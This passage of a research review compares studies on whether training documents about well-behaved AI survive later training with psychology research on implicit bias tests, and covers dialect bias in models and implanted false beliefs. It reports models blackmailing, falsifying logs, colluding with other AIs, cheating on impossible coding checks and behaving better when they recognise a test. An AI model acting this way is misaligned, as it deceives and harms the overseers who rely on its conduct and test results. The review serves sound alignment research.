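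On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the model trained on good documents still scored best and the one trained on bad documents still scored worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, partly because all three models scored much higher. They were even smaller on the textbook questions, which the documents had not covered.

On five of the seven chat tests, however, the model trained on good documents and the one trained on bad documents behaved about equally well. The seven tests included real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tended to elicit deception, requests that tested compliance with OpenAI's published rules, and a blackmail scenario. The good-document model did better on blackmail, while the bad-document model did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither.

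The agent tests gave the models chances to break rules covertly or to cheat on impossible programming tasks, where they could pass the automatic checks only by cheating. The model trained on good documents did best on tests of colluding with other AIs and falsifying logs, but worst on a test of checking long documents. The three models' average results across all the agent tests did not differ significantly.

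On the questions closest to the documents, the differences survived reasoning training, so that training did not erase everything the documents had taught. The documents may never have affected how the model behaves as an agent. If so, the agent tests had no effect for reinforcement learning to erase. Testing the models on the same agent tasks before and after reasoning training could show whether the training removed an effect or there never was one, if a model can manage such tasks at all before it has learned to reason.

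### Two per cent of conflicting examples

Baines and colleagues published the most severe test so far in September 2026. It builds on their experiment with AI clerks, in which documents about the charter led a model to follow it in 90% of conflicts. That model, GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters), was trained on 190 million tokens about charter-following clerks, then briefly on general chat, before it was trained on any examples of the task.

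The researchers then repeated the training with one change to the examples. In the original 8,192, the charter's crew was always the cheapest, and so the most profitable. In the new set, the charter's crew was not the cheapest in 164 examples (2%), and in those the clerk chose the cheapest crew. After this training, the model followed the charter 13% of the time.

The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air chose the charter's crew in cases of conflict. The control model had midtraining on general text only.

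| Midtraining documents | No conflicting examples | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Charter-following clerks | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Profit-seeking clerks | 5% | 0% | 38% |

More documents barely helped. A model trained on a billion tokens of charter documents still dropped from 89% to 17%. Two of three smaller models also lost most of what they had learned from the documents. The documents had never influenced the third and smallest model, which has 4 billion parameters.

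The amount of conflicting text was very small, but Baines and colleagues give it as 45,000 tokens in one place, 80,000 in another and 180,000 in a third. Each of the 164 examples was between 300 and 1,200 tokens long, so together they must contain at least 49,200 tokens, which rules out the lowest figure. About 80,000 fits one pass through all 164, at just under 500 tokens each. The model was trained on the examples twice, which may account for most of the highest figure. The 190 million tokens of documents also include repetition, because the model was trained on the same 47.5 million tokens four times.

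The model learned directly from even fewer than 80,000 tokens. Training adjusted it to predict only the clerk's answers, which made up about 2% of each example, so the conflicting answers came to roughly 1,600 tokens per pass through the data.

But the result is less strange than the token counts suggest. Both rules gave the same answer in the other 8,028 examples, so the model could learn which rule to follow only from the 164. A model that followed the charter would get all 164 wrong, while a model that pursued profit would get all 8,192 examples right. Training therefore rewards pursuing profit, however small the advantage.

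Some of the documents' influence remained, much more in one direction than in the other. After seeing 2% of examples that favoured the charter, the model trained on profit documents still chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's (46% against 38%), while the control chose the charter's crew 77% of the time after the same examples. Baines and colleagues nonetheless describe the preference as reversing both ways.

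Odds make the comparison clearer, because percentages near 0 or 100 can change little even when the odds change a lot. The charter documents multiplied the odds of choosing the charter's crew over the cheapest by about 19 without conflicting examples, and by about 3 after the profit examples. The profit documents divided the same odds by about 12 without conflicting examples, and by about 10 after the charter examples. These are single training runs, so the exact factors are uncertain, but the profit documents seem to have kept most of their effect.

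On average, the charter's crew cost about one and a half times as much as the cheapest. Before seeing conflicting examples, the model followed the charter almost regardless of the price difference, but afterwards it abandoned the charter more readily as the difference grew.

In conversation, the two charter-trained models were still nearly indistinguishable. The one that now mostly pursued profit showed as much knowledge of the charter as the one that followed it, and was about as likely to endorse following rules over making money.

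### Conflicting examples with more realistic values

Baines and colleagues also repeated part of Li and colleagues' experiments with documents about a specification. They used Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, and replaced a growing share of its good examples with examples that violated the specification. They measured how often the model misbehaved as an agent in scenarios like Anthropic's blackmail test.

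| Share of violating examples | With documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

With 20% bad examples, misbehaviour in the model with documents returned to 67%, its level before any of this training. Baines and colleagues consider the documents' effect much less robust than Li and colleagues' results had suggested. With 2% bad examples, both models got worse by a similar amount, and the model with documents was still 34 points better than the one without, compared with 38 points when there were no bad examples.

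The remaining examples probably explain why this result is so different from the one with the clerks. Here, the other 98%, which amounted to thousands of examples, showed the model following the specification and giving reasons for doing so, whereas in the clerks' world nothing offset the bad examples. When Baines and colleagues used 10% charter examples, 10% profit examples and 80% ambiguous ones, most of the documents' benefit disappeared even though the conflicting examples were balanced. Later examples therefore seem to help only if they consistently support the same behavior.

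### Rules that later training never shows

Later training can endanger the change by leaving parts of it out, as well as by contradicting it. Developers hope that a model that has read a full description of good character will keep all of it when post-training shows only a few parts. Baines and colleagues tested this with the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew. The documents included all seven, but the later examples depended on only five. One of the missing rules disqualified crews that had already made three voyages that week.

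In this test, every later example followed the charter. The models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without the documents. On cases that depended on the other two rules, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's success rate from 19% to 53% and a 27-billion-parameter model's from 26% to 37%. The documents helped, but a model that breaks an important rule about half the time has not adopted it in any useful sense.

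Even this benefit depended partly on worked examples in the documents. When the researchers replaced documents that applied the two rules to particular cases with documents that only described them, the improvement shrank in both models. In a related test, they removed the worked examples of every rule from the documents for a 12-billion-parameter model, then trained the model on ambiguous examples. It chose the charter's crew in 37% of conflicts, compared with 65% with the worked examples and 22% with no charter documents. These results make it seem less likely that documents can teach conduct nobody knows how to demonstrate.

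An experiment in a second invented setting produced a result closer to forgetting. Baines and colleagues wrote documents about "Python 4", a fictional programming language with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. They then trained models on programs that used four of the rules and never needed four others. The models used those other four rules less and less, even though none of the programs broke them.

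| Model and type of rule | Before examples | After 256 | After 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 billion parameters, rules shown | 76% | 90% | 91% |
| 110 billion parameters, rules not shown | 75% | 68% | 50% |
| 12 billion parameters, rules shown | 16% | 81% | 83% |
| 12 billion parameters, rules not shown | 48% | 25% | 9% |

This is the closest result in these experiments to the decay that psychologists find in people, since nobody trained the models to drop the missing rules. The comparison is loose, though, because a thousand programs without a certain feature are mild evidence that programs don't have it, and a model that predicts text well should adjust its predictions accordingly. The larger model also forgot less, and it became no worse at one of the four rules, the one about how to write large numbers.

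Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect of the charter documents. Baines and colleagues started with a finished 26-billion-parameter model and added the parameter changes that midtraining had made to its base version. They then rewarded the model for correct answers to ambiguous cases. When it answered without reasoning first, it chose the charter's crew only about 8 points more often than the control did, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. Supervised training on the same kind of cases had preserved a larger difference.

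When the model did reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter, used it to narrow the candidates, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues can't yet tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Since the rewards never favoured profit over the charter, the model may have settled on profit because comparing prices is simpler than applying seven rules in order.

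Reinforcement learning did not always have this effect. A reasoning model rewarded for writing working Python 4 programs used the missing rules somewhat more as training went on. Its use of those rules levelled off at around 20%, while its use of the demonstrated rules passed 70%.

### Why the laboratories' results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the later training rewarded. Anthropic rewarded harmlessness, and the documents' effect lasted. Baines and colleagues trained their clerks on examples whose only evidence about the choice between rules contradicted the charter documents, and most of the documents' effect vanished. Where good examples far outnumbered bad ones, as with Qwen2.5-32B, most of the documents' advantage remained.

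Rewards can't fully explain the results. Tice and colleagues' models kept their differences through 728 million tokens of training unrelated to safety, while OpenAI's models showed no consistent differences on agent tasks after training that also ignored safety. Both teams used the same documents, so the documents can't explain the discrepancy either. One likely cause is how closely the tests resembled the documents. Tice and colleagues asked about situations much like those in the documents, and OpenAI found the expected order when it asked the same questions. OpenAI's chat and agent tests were much less like the documents.

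Yet Anthropic's tests also differed greatly from its documents, which did not cover blackmail. Quantity doesn't explain its better result, since its largest sets of documents were about as big as OpenAI's. The content may explain it, because Tice and colleagues' documents show an AI making the right choice in a series of dilemmas, while Anthropic's describe a whole character and the reasons behind its conduct. But Anthropic also used different models and followed the documents with training that supported them, so the content alone can't be credited with the better result. A useful next experiment would be to give a model trained on constitution documents OpenAI's reasoning training, without safety tasks, and then run OpenAI's agent tests on it.

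All of these experiments have limits that make broad conclusions risky. Most rest on one training run per condition. Baines and colleagues worked mainly with a simple game and copied published methods, which they expect are worse than those of the leading companies. OpenAI tried only one kind of document and added it only in midtraining.

Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the amount of training text decides what lasts. If it did, 190 million tokens about the charter should have easily outweighed 80,000 tokens of conflicting examples. Elasticity could explain the result as the model returning to a preference for profit from pretraining, since the control also leaned that way. But 164 examples in favour of the charter moved the control the other way, from 37% to 77%. A small number of examples can apparently push a model in either direction if they show exactly what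 to do in the situation where it will be tested and nothing else in the training data conflicts with them.

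## Self-report, indirect measures and behaviour

After a few conflicting examples, Baines and colleagues' clerks abandoned the charter and pursued profit, but in conversation they still endorsed following rules. A developer who only asked them about their values would have missed the change. Psychologists who use the IAT run the opposite risk. They want to lower people's scores because they expect those with lower scores to treat others more fairly, but a person's score can fall without any change in how they treat others.

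### How steady an IAT score is

Researchers check how consistent a test is by giving it to the same people twice and correlating the results. The correlation is typically around 0.5 for the full-length IAT, compared with the 0.25 that Lai and colleagues got from their shortened version. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) reports that most other implicit tests are less consistent than the full-length IAT. But 0.5 is still too low for judging one person. *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care*, a review of research on bias in medicine, concludes that the test is not useful for labelling individuals as racist or sexist, or for predicting what they will do.

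In *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes*, Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023) examined which influences on IAT scores are unstable. They used statistical models to separate the influence of associations from the effort to answer correctly in data from 2,036 people who had taken a race IAT twice. The effort to be accurate was fairly stable, but the associations were not. A person's score may therefore stay similar partly because they do the task with similar care each time, which has little to do with race. Elder and colleagues could not tell whether the associations shift with context or are stable but hard to measure.

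### Predicting what people do

Many studies have measured both people's IAT scores and their behaviour, and psychologists have combined the results in several meta-analyses. Anthony Greenwald and others published a large one in 2009, Frederick Oswald and others a more critical one in 2013, and a team led by Benedek Kurdi another in 2019. Forscher and colleagues list the average correlations each found. The last column of the table gives the share of people with above-average IAT scores who would also behave with above-average bias, assuming that scores and behaviour both follow bell curves. This share would be 50% if scores did not predict behaviour.

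| Meta-analysis | Average correlation | Variation in behaviour explained | High scorers who behave with above-average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald and others, 2009 | 0.27 | 7% | 59% |
| Oswald and others, 2013 | 0.14 | 2% | 54% |
| Kurdi and others, 2019 | 0.10 | 1% | 53% |

The analyses differ partly because they cover different topics. Greenwald's included politics and shopping, while Oswald's dealt with race and ethnicity. Correlations tend to be smallest for topics like race relations, where people's quick reactions and considered views often conflict. Researchers must also decide which outcomes count as behaviour, and Forscher and colleagues warn that these judgements can lead to very different conclusions.

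Later evidence supports the lower figures. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* compared the IAT with three similar tests on 250 outcomes. The IAT's average correlation with the outcomes was 0.079, and the highest average among the four tests was 0.098. The IAT predicted 60% of the outcomes better than chance, so the relationship is real but very weak. In *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues (2019) conclude that the test adds almost nothing to what researchers can learn by asking people directly.

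Greenwald and other defenders of the IAT reply that statistically small effects can have large social consequences. Suppose a slight bias among employers cuts a group's chance of an interview from 10% to 9%. Nobody would notice it in a single decision, but across a million applications the group would lose 10,000 interviews. This is a good reason to care about small biases, but it doesn't show that the IAT identifies the people responsible, or that lowering their scores would prevent the loss.

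Another defence is that noisy measurements hide real relationships. The expected correlation is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the behavioural measure)

If the true correlation is 0.20 and both measures have a reliability of 0.5, researchers will observe a correlation of only 0.10. Behavioural measures can easily be that unreliable, because many studies record a single act, such as where someone sits. Correcting for unreliability is legitimate, but the corrected correlation describes how well a perfect test would predict behaviour, and no such test exists.

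Some defenders argue that the IAT could be useful even if it measures the same attitudes as a questionnaire. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, answers that it would then have to improve predictions by a worthwhile amount, and finds no evidence that it does. The IAT looks more useful for comparing places than people. Forscher and colleagues point out that life expectancy helps predict other things about a population without causing them, and average IAT scores might do the same.

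### Lower scores, much the same behaviour

Even a strong correlation between scores and behaviour would not show that changing a score changes behaviour. A thermometer reading predicts illness well, but cooling the thermometer does not cure the patient. Experiments that change people's scores and then measure their behaviour provide better evidence.

The 492 studies that Forscher and colleagues analysed were all experiments of this kind, with 571 separate samples. The studies compared many different procedures, so the team used network meta-analysis. If one study compares counter-stereotypes with no treatment, and another compares a goal of being fair with no treatment, the difference between their results indirectly compares the two procedures.

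Procedures that weakened an association directly, for example by showing participants admired Black people, lowered implicit bias by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. Giving participants a goal of responding without bias lowered it by 0.29. The real effects are probably smaller, because non-significant results appeared only a little over a third as often as expected, which suggests that many went unpublished.

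People's stated views of the groups changed less than their implicit scores did, and the effects on behaviour were mostly trivial. Only 94 samples included a behavioural outcome, such as seating distance or a donation, and some of these were only intentions. Procedures that weakened associations directly reduced biased behaviour by 0.10 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.20). The largest effect on behaviour was an increase in bias of 0.39 standard deviations, from six procedures that threatened people's sense of identity but hardly changed implicit scores.

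In 63 samples, the team had enough data to test whether procedures changed behaviour by changing implicit scores, and they found no evidence that they did. In a larger set of 187 samples, they also found no evidence that procedures changed what people said about the groups by changing implicit scores.

Across these experiments, the correlation between implicit scores and behaviour was 0.09. Even if that correlation were entirely causal, lowering scores by 0.23 standard deviations would change behaviour by only 0.23 × 0.09, or about 0.02 standard deviations. An effect that small is very hard to detect, so the results can't prove that associations have no influence on behaviour. But they give an organisation little reason to expect that an exercise that lowers its staff's IAT scores will make them behave more fairly.

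Forscher and colleagues consider several explanations. Some of the behavioural tasks may have had little to do with the associations measured. The measurements may have been too noisy, or the procedures may have taught people to handle the test without changing their associations. The most radical possibility is that associations are traces of a social environment and don't drive behaviour. If so, it would be better to change the environment, or teach people to resist its influence, than to try to change the associations.

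A 2012 experiment by Colin Smith, Kate Ratliff and Brian Nosek is hard to reconcile with the scar explanation. They told people that new policy proposals came from either Democrats or Republicans. People's implicit attitudes to the proposals accounted for the party label's effect on what they said about them, both immediately and five days later. Forscher and colleagues had excluded studies of new attitudes like these, so implicit attitudes may matter more while people are still making up their minds. The experiment did not test behaviour.

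### Models that learned to sound fair

Language models can also give approved answers to direct questions while doing worse on indirect tests. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) used the matched guise, a method from linguistics in which listeners judge the same message in two dialects. The team used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English, as well as unpaired tweets in both dialects. Without mentioning race, they asked models what the writer was like and compared the probabilities of words such as "lazy" and "intelligent".

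To test the effect of human feedback, the team compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on people's ratings of its replies. They scored the adjectives each model favoured from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). For direct questions about Black people, the average rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For writers of African American English, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that chance could easily explain.

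The stereotypes also affected decisions. The models tested, which included GPT-4, convicted 69% of defendants when the only evidence was a text the defendant had written in African American English, and 62% when the text was in standard English. For first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 28% of cases with African American English and 23% with standard English. No court decides cases this way, but the only relevant difference between the defendants was how they wrote.

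Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, says in Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* (2024) that current training methods "just mask the problem". He may be right, but the team attributes the problem to common human feedback datasets, which contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. This suggests a simpler explanation, that training changed how the model describes Black people when someone names them but not how it judges dialect. The model would then have had two dispositions, and training would have changed one without hiding the other. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also differ in more than human feedback, so comparing them does not isolate its effect.

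*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the IAT for eight models. GPT-4 had done very well on standard bias tests. For example, when a question did not contain enough information to choose between two people, it said so 98% of the time. The new test gave the model two names and a list of words, and had it write one name after each word. If the names are Julia and Ben and the list contains wedding and office words, the score is the share of wedding words that go to Julia, plus the share of office words that go to Ben, minus 1. If Julia gets 3 of 7 wedding words and Ben gets 6 of 7 office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.29. Zero means no bias and 1 is the maximum.

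The models showed stereotypical associations on 19 of the 21 topics. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". The team also had models make choices, such as which of Julia and Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. These choices tended to follow the stereotypes too. GPT-4 was less biased when it judged one person at a time, as it does in many standard tests.

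A one-point rise in GPT-4's association score multiplied the odds of a biased choice by 2.68, enough to turn an even chance into 73%. This link is stronger than any that psychologists have found using the IAT for race. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same conversation, so it may have stayed consistent with the word list it had just written. The choices also closely resembled the word lists. Bai and colleagues also caution against comparing the scores with people's, because the human IAT depends on reaction times and their test does not.

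### Retests on newer models

Several teams repeated these tests in 2026, mostly on models released in 2024 and 2025, so their results may not hold for the strongest current models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models, including Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3, to rate the same tweets that Hofmann and colleagues had used. The models still rated African American English lower on traits such as intelligence and politeness, and the gap was wider when they rated both versions of a tweet together.

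Naming the dialect widened the gap further. The two tests measured different things, so this result may not contradict Hofmann and colleagues, although it seems to. A model may have learned to speak well of Black people in general without learning how to treat a tweet labelled as African American English.

Kondapally and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same rating. This narrowed the gap on several traits when the model rated tweets separately, which was the measure the training targeted. The improvement did not hold consistently when the model compared tweets side by side.

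Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open models on words that a landlord, neighbour or roommate might use. The models linked African American English with negative words more strongly than they did standard English (d = 0.18), but this effect was only modestly larger than those from swapping trivial details, such as whether a person liked red or blue. Some opposites both became more likely, such as "dirty" and "clean" for a roommate who wrote in African American English, which is hard to explain as simple prejudice. The models were also much worse at predicting the dialect than standard English, so part of the effect may come from unfamiliarity.

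Bai and colleagues' word test has held up better, but its results now depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the test on 15 stereotypes, with and without letting models reason first.

| Model family | Average bias without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
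| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning did not reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the faintly negative tone of the word "cause", so it apparently didn't weaken associations in general. The GPT and Claude models may have detected that the task was about stereotypes and then applied what they had learned about avoiding them.

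Models show the same split between direct answers and word-test results for other social groups. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found that seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, showed no bias when asked directly. But on the word test, in both English and Spanish, they mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender".

### What models say about their own character

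A developer who wants to know whether training has made a model more honest or agreeable might give it a personality questionnaire. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave questionnaires to 12 finished assistants and then tested their behaviour, for example by checking whether they changed their answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed. Only about 24% of the possible links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people would predict, which is about what would be expected by chance.

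The team also prompted the models to adopt an agreeable persona. This greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had no detectable effect on how often they gave in to users. Self-reports matched behaviour better in some of the largest models, and clearly better than chance in one of them, Qwen3 235B. A prompt is also a much weaker intervention than training on millions of documents. Still, a better questionnaire score after such training would be poor evidence that the model will act differently.

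### How deeply models believe implanted facts

Positive text about AI includes the claim that AIs behave well. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) investigated whether models believe the claims in documents they are trained on or only repeat them. They used false facts so that the implanted answer would be easy to tell from the correct one. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

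They tried three ways of implanting 24 such facts in Llama 3.3 70B. They described the fact in the prompt, edited the model's parameters directly, or used synthetic document finetuning with 40,000 documents per fact and as many ordinary web pages. They then tested the model in several ways:

- *Direct questions.* The model answers an open question about the fact.
- *Indirect tasks.* It writes software for a smart oven, explains safety rules in a bakery, or estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these requests mentions the temperature.
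- *Pressure.* The researchers tell it that its training included something false, have it look for errors in a text that assumes the fact, or let another model argue against it for four turns.
- *Internal representations.* A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, checks whether the model represents the claim as it represents true statements.

Direct editing mostly failed. Prompting worked well on direct questions and indirect tasks, but the model often gave up the false claim under pressure. After synthetic document finetuning, the model generally used the claim in its work and defended it in argument, sometimes trying to persuade its opponent. Giving another model, Qwen3 32B, more time to reason made almost no difference.

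Whether a fact took hold depended on how plausible it was. The team had the most success with recent events that appeared rarely or never in the model's training data, and the least with claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A model trained on that claim used it to solve physics problems, so a test made up only of such problems would have suggested that the model firmly believed it. But the model could still identify the claim as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

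An ordinary probe classified most of the implanted claims as true. The team then trained a stricter probe to find any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements, and it could distinguish all but the most plausible claims from true ones. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claims it distinguished, because the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than normal web text, and the probe may have detected traces of that wording.

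*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to produce beliefs as deep as those from synthetic document finetuning, but with less effort, by training a model to believe whatever facts appear in a special part of the prompt. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model gave up these beliefs under repeated argument more easily than models gave up beliefs from synthetic document finetuning.

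These results are encouraging for developers who want a model to do more than recite its training documents. But Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts and left values for later work. A model could firmly believe that well-designed AIs accept being switched off, and mention this in every relevant essay, without being any more inclined to accept being switched off itself. To test that inclination, a developer would have to put the model in a situation where it could resist.

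### When the subject recognises the test

Measures also fail when the person or model taking the test works out what the tester wants and responds accordingly. Psychologists call this impression management in people. Early studies suggested that the IAT was hard to fake, but later ones, including Lai and colleagues' sham intervention, showed that people can fake it when given specific instructions. In Forscher and colleagues' data, giving people a goal of showing less bias lowered IAT scores by 0.38 standard deviations but scores on other implicit tests by only 0.14. We would expect this difference if some participants had learned to manage the IAT in particular.

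Training can affect a model's behaviour much as concern for reputation affects a person's. Developers reward good behaviour in test-like situations, so a model may learn to behave well when a situation looks like a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise tests.

Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and misbehaves half the time when it doesn't. If it recognises one test in five, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The developer then trains it on thousands of documents about AI safety, and it learns to recognise four tests in five. The measured rate falls to 0.2 × 50%, or 10%, but the model still misbehaves half the time with users it takes to be real.

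Anthropic's 2025 research on its blackmail scenario suggests that recognising a test can strongly affect a model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in fewer than 7% of runs where it wrote that it was in a test. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so part of the gap may have another cause. For example, a model already heading towards blackmail may be less likely to question the scenario. A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has.

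Documents about AI behaviour are especially likely to cause this problem, because many describe the situations that testers use and so could help a model recognise a test. This is less of a concern for Tice and colleagues' results, because their comparison included documents about bad AIs, which should have made the tests just as recognisable. Anthropic had no such comparison for its stories and constitution documents, so better recognition of the tests could explain some of the fall in blackmail.

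Developers can reduce the problem by making tests resemble ordinary work, by checking whether training changed how often the model suspects a test, and by comparing only runs in which it apparently didn't suspect one. They can also study real use after release, much as psychologists can observe people who don't know they are being studied. Evidence from real use is the hardest to fake, but serious misbehaviour may be too rare there for anyone to measure a change.

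| Measure in people | Nearest counterpart in models | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Questions about the model's values or character | Which answers the subject knows or approves of | Whether the subject acts on them |
| IAT | Word association test | Associations that direct questions miss | How the subject will behave |
| Judging one message in two dialects | The same, with written text | Unequal judgements when nobody names the group | Whether prejudice or unfamiliarity is the cause |
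| Cross-examination | Debate with another model | Whether a belief survives pressure | Whether the belief guides action |
| Choices in a laboratory | Decisions and tasks with tools | Conduct in that situation | Conduct when the subject suspects no test |
| Brain activity, very loosely | Probes of internal representations | Whether the model represents a claim as true | Whether it will act on the claim |
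| Observation in daily life | Records of real use | Conduct that matters in practice | Rare behaviour, or what caused a change |

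## Adding a new association and overriding an old one

Slocum and colleagues found it easier to implant new facts in a model than facts that contradicted its basic knowledge. Psychologists have found a similar difference in people. An attitude to an unknown group can form within minutes, but a later attempt to reverse it may change only what people say. How well positive text about AI is likely to work therefore depends partly on whether the model has already learned something that contradicts it.

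### Niffites and Luupites

Gregg, Seibt and Banaji (2006), in *Easier Done Than Undone*, studied attitudes to two invented groups, the Niffites and the Luupites, which let the researchers control everything participants knew about them. The spelling of a name showed the person's group, so Eskannif was a Niffite and Neenolup was a Luupite.

In the first experiment, some schoolgirls in Southampton read a story in which one group massacred the other. Others sorted members' names 240 times, with a flattering or unflattering word appearing just before each name. The rest were only asked to suppose that one group was peaceful and law-abiding and the other violent and lawless. All three methods produced a preference for the good group in the girls' ratings and on an IAT, although the IAT result for the story fell just short of significance. Supposing worked about as well on the IAT as sorting. With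 only 32 girls in the analysis, the experiment could have missed real differences between the methods, but supposing was also enough in a second experiment with 64 students.

Gregg and colleagues then tried to reverse the preference. Students at Yale read the story, did the sorting and took both tests. The experimenter told half of them that a programming error had swapped the two groups, and asked them to take the tests again as if the good group were bad and the bad group good. These students' ratings reversed, but their IAT scores still favoured the group that had been good at first.

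In the last experiment, some students in Würzburg read a second, longer story in which the aggressors overthrew their dictatorship and tried to make amends, while the embittered victims turned to terrorism and assassinated the reformed country's president. Ratings reversed again, but the IAT preference didn't shrink. Another group, who only had to suppose that the two peoples had swapped characters, showed a weaker IAT preference afterwards, still in the original direction.

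Gregg and colleagues call implicit attitudes "asymmetrically malleable", easier to acquire than to discard. They compare them to a blotchy picture of a Dalmatian, in which people take a while to make out the dog but then can't stop seeing it. They don't claim that such attitudes never change. With about 16 people in each Würzburg group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest weakening. Small groups less easily explain why IAT scores kept the same direction after the same people's ratings had reversed.

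### Evidence that changes the meaning of earlier evidence

In the Würzburg story, the massacre had still happened even though the two groups later changed. Mann and Ferguson (2015), in *Can We Undo Our First Impressions?*, tested what happens when new information changes the meaning of the old. Participants read about a man who broke into his neighbours' houses, rummaged through them and caused damage, and they formed a negative implicit impression of him. When they then learned that the houses had been on fire and that he was looking for trapped children, their implicit impression became positive. Thomas Mann describes the experiments in SPSP's *Can We Undo Our First Impressions*.

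The fire reflected well on the man, so the reversal might have come simply from learning something good about him. Other participants therefore learned instead that he had once jumped in front of a subway train to save a baby, which people in a pilot test had rated as equally admirable. This shifted the implicit impression much less and did not reverse it. Unlike the fire, saving the baby gave participants no reason to see the burglary as a rescue. The reversal lasted at least three days, but it happened only when participants had enough attention to spare to think through the new information.

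In *Easier Done than Undone… by Some of the People*, Wyer reused Gregg's materials and also found that the asymmetry held for some people, some of the time, depending on how fully they thought about the evidence.

New facts can also reverse an impression if they reveal a great deal about someone's character. In work by Jeremy Cone and Melissa Ferguson, participants read about a hundred good deeds by a man called Bob, then learned that he had been convicted of child molestation, which reversed their implicit impression of him. Ordinary facts have less effect. In a study by Robert Rydell and others, participants read a hundred statements about Bob, then statements that implied the opposite about him. Their stated opinions changed readily, but their implicit ones changed only gradually as they read more of the new statements.

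In *How effectively can implicit evaluations be updated?*, Mann, Kurdi and Banaji (2019) gave 2,124 participants a harsher first lesson, repeatedly pairing a stranger with the sound of screams. Telling participants something revealing about the stranger's behaviour then improved the stranger's IAT scores, whether or not it explained the screams, and the improvement was still there a day later. Implicit impressions can therefore change without reinterpretation. Telling participants to suppose that the pairings had been different had no effect, which may help explain the result at Yale. The students there had to imagine that the groups were swapped, and they learned nothing new about what either group had done.

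A reversal might only suppress the old impression, which could then return. *The robustness of implicit evaluation updating* reports ten experiments on this with 3,103 participants. Reversals from bad to good lasted two days without weakening. When participants then saw unrelated negative information, their implicit impression of the person turned negative again, much as a few shocks can bring back a rat's extinguished fear. But the impression became just as negative in participants who had learned only good things about the person, and in those who had learned nothing. The negative information alone was enough to produce the relapse, so the relapse isn't evidence that the original impression had survived.

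Some of the old association may still remain. In two experiments, Korkmaz and Ferguson (2022), in *Reinterpreting Negative Behaviors*, found that people came to like someone who had done harm to save a life, but still associated that person with threat.

All these experiments concern strangers whom participants had known for only a few minutes. The fire explains everything bad they had heard about the burglar, but no single fact could explain everything an adult has heard about a race. The exercises in Lai and colleagues' contest instead gave participants new examples, as the subway rescue did.

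### Associations or beliefs

Psychologists disagree about what an implicit attitude consists of. Rydell and Allen McConnell defend the associative account, in which it is a set of links that build up slowly as things occur together, in a mental system separate from reasoning. Jan De Houwer defends the propositional account, in which implicit and explicit attitudes both rest on beliefs about how things are related. A proposition specifies whether Bob started the fire or put it out, whereas an association only connects Bob, children and fire.

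The accounts make the same prediction for most experiments, but they differ most when someone learns an attitude through repeated pairings and then hears a statement that contradicts it. The associative account predicts that a few sentences should have little effect on links built by direct experience. Mann and colleagues designed their experiments with the screams to test this case, and the sentences did change the attitude. The associative account also doesn't easily explain why the schoolgirls formed an implicit preference by supposing, or why Kurdi and colleagues found that describing a set of pairings lowered IAT scores more than showing them.

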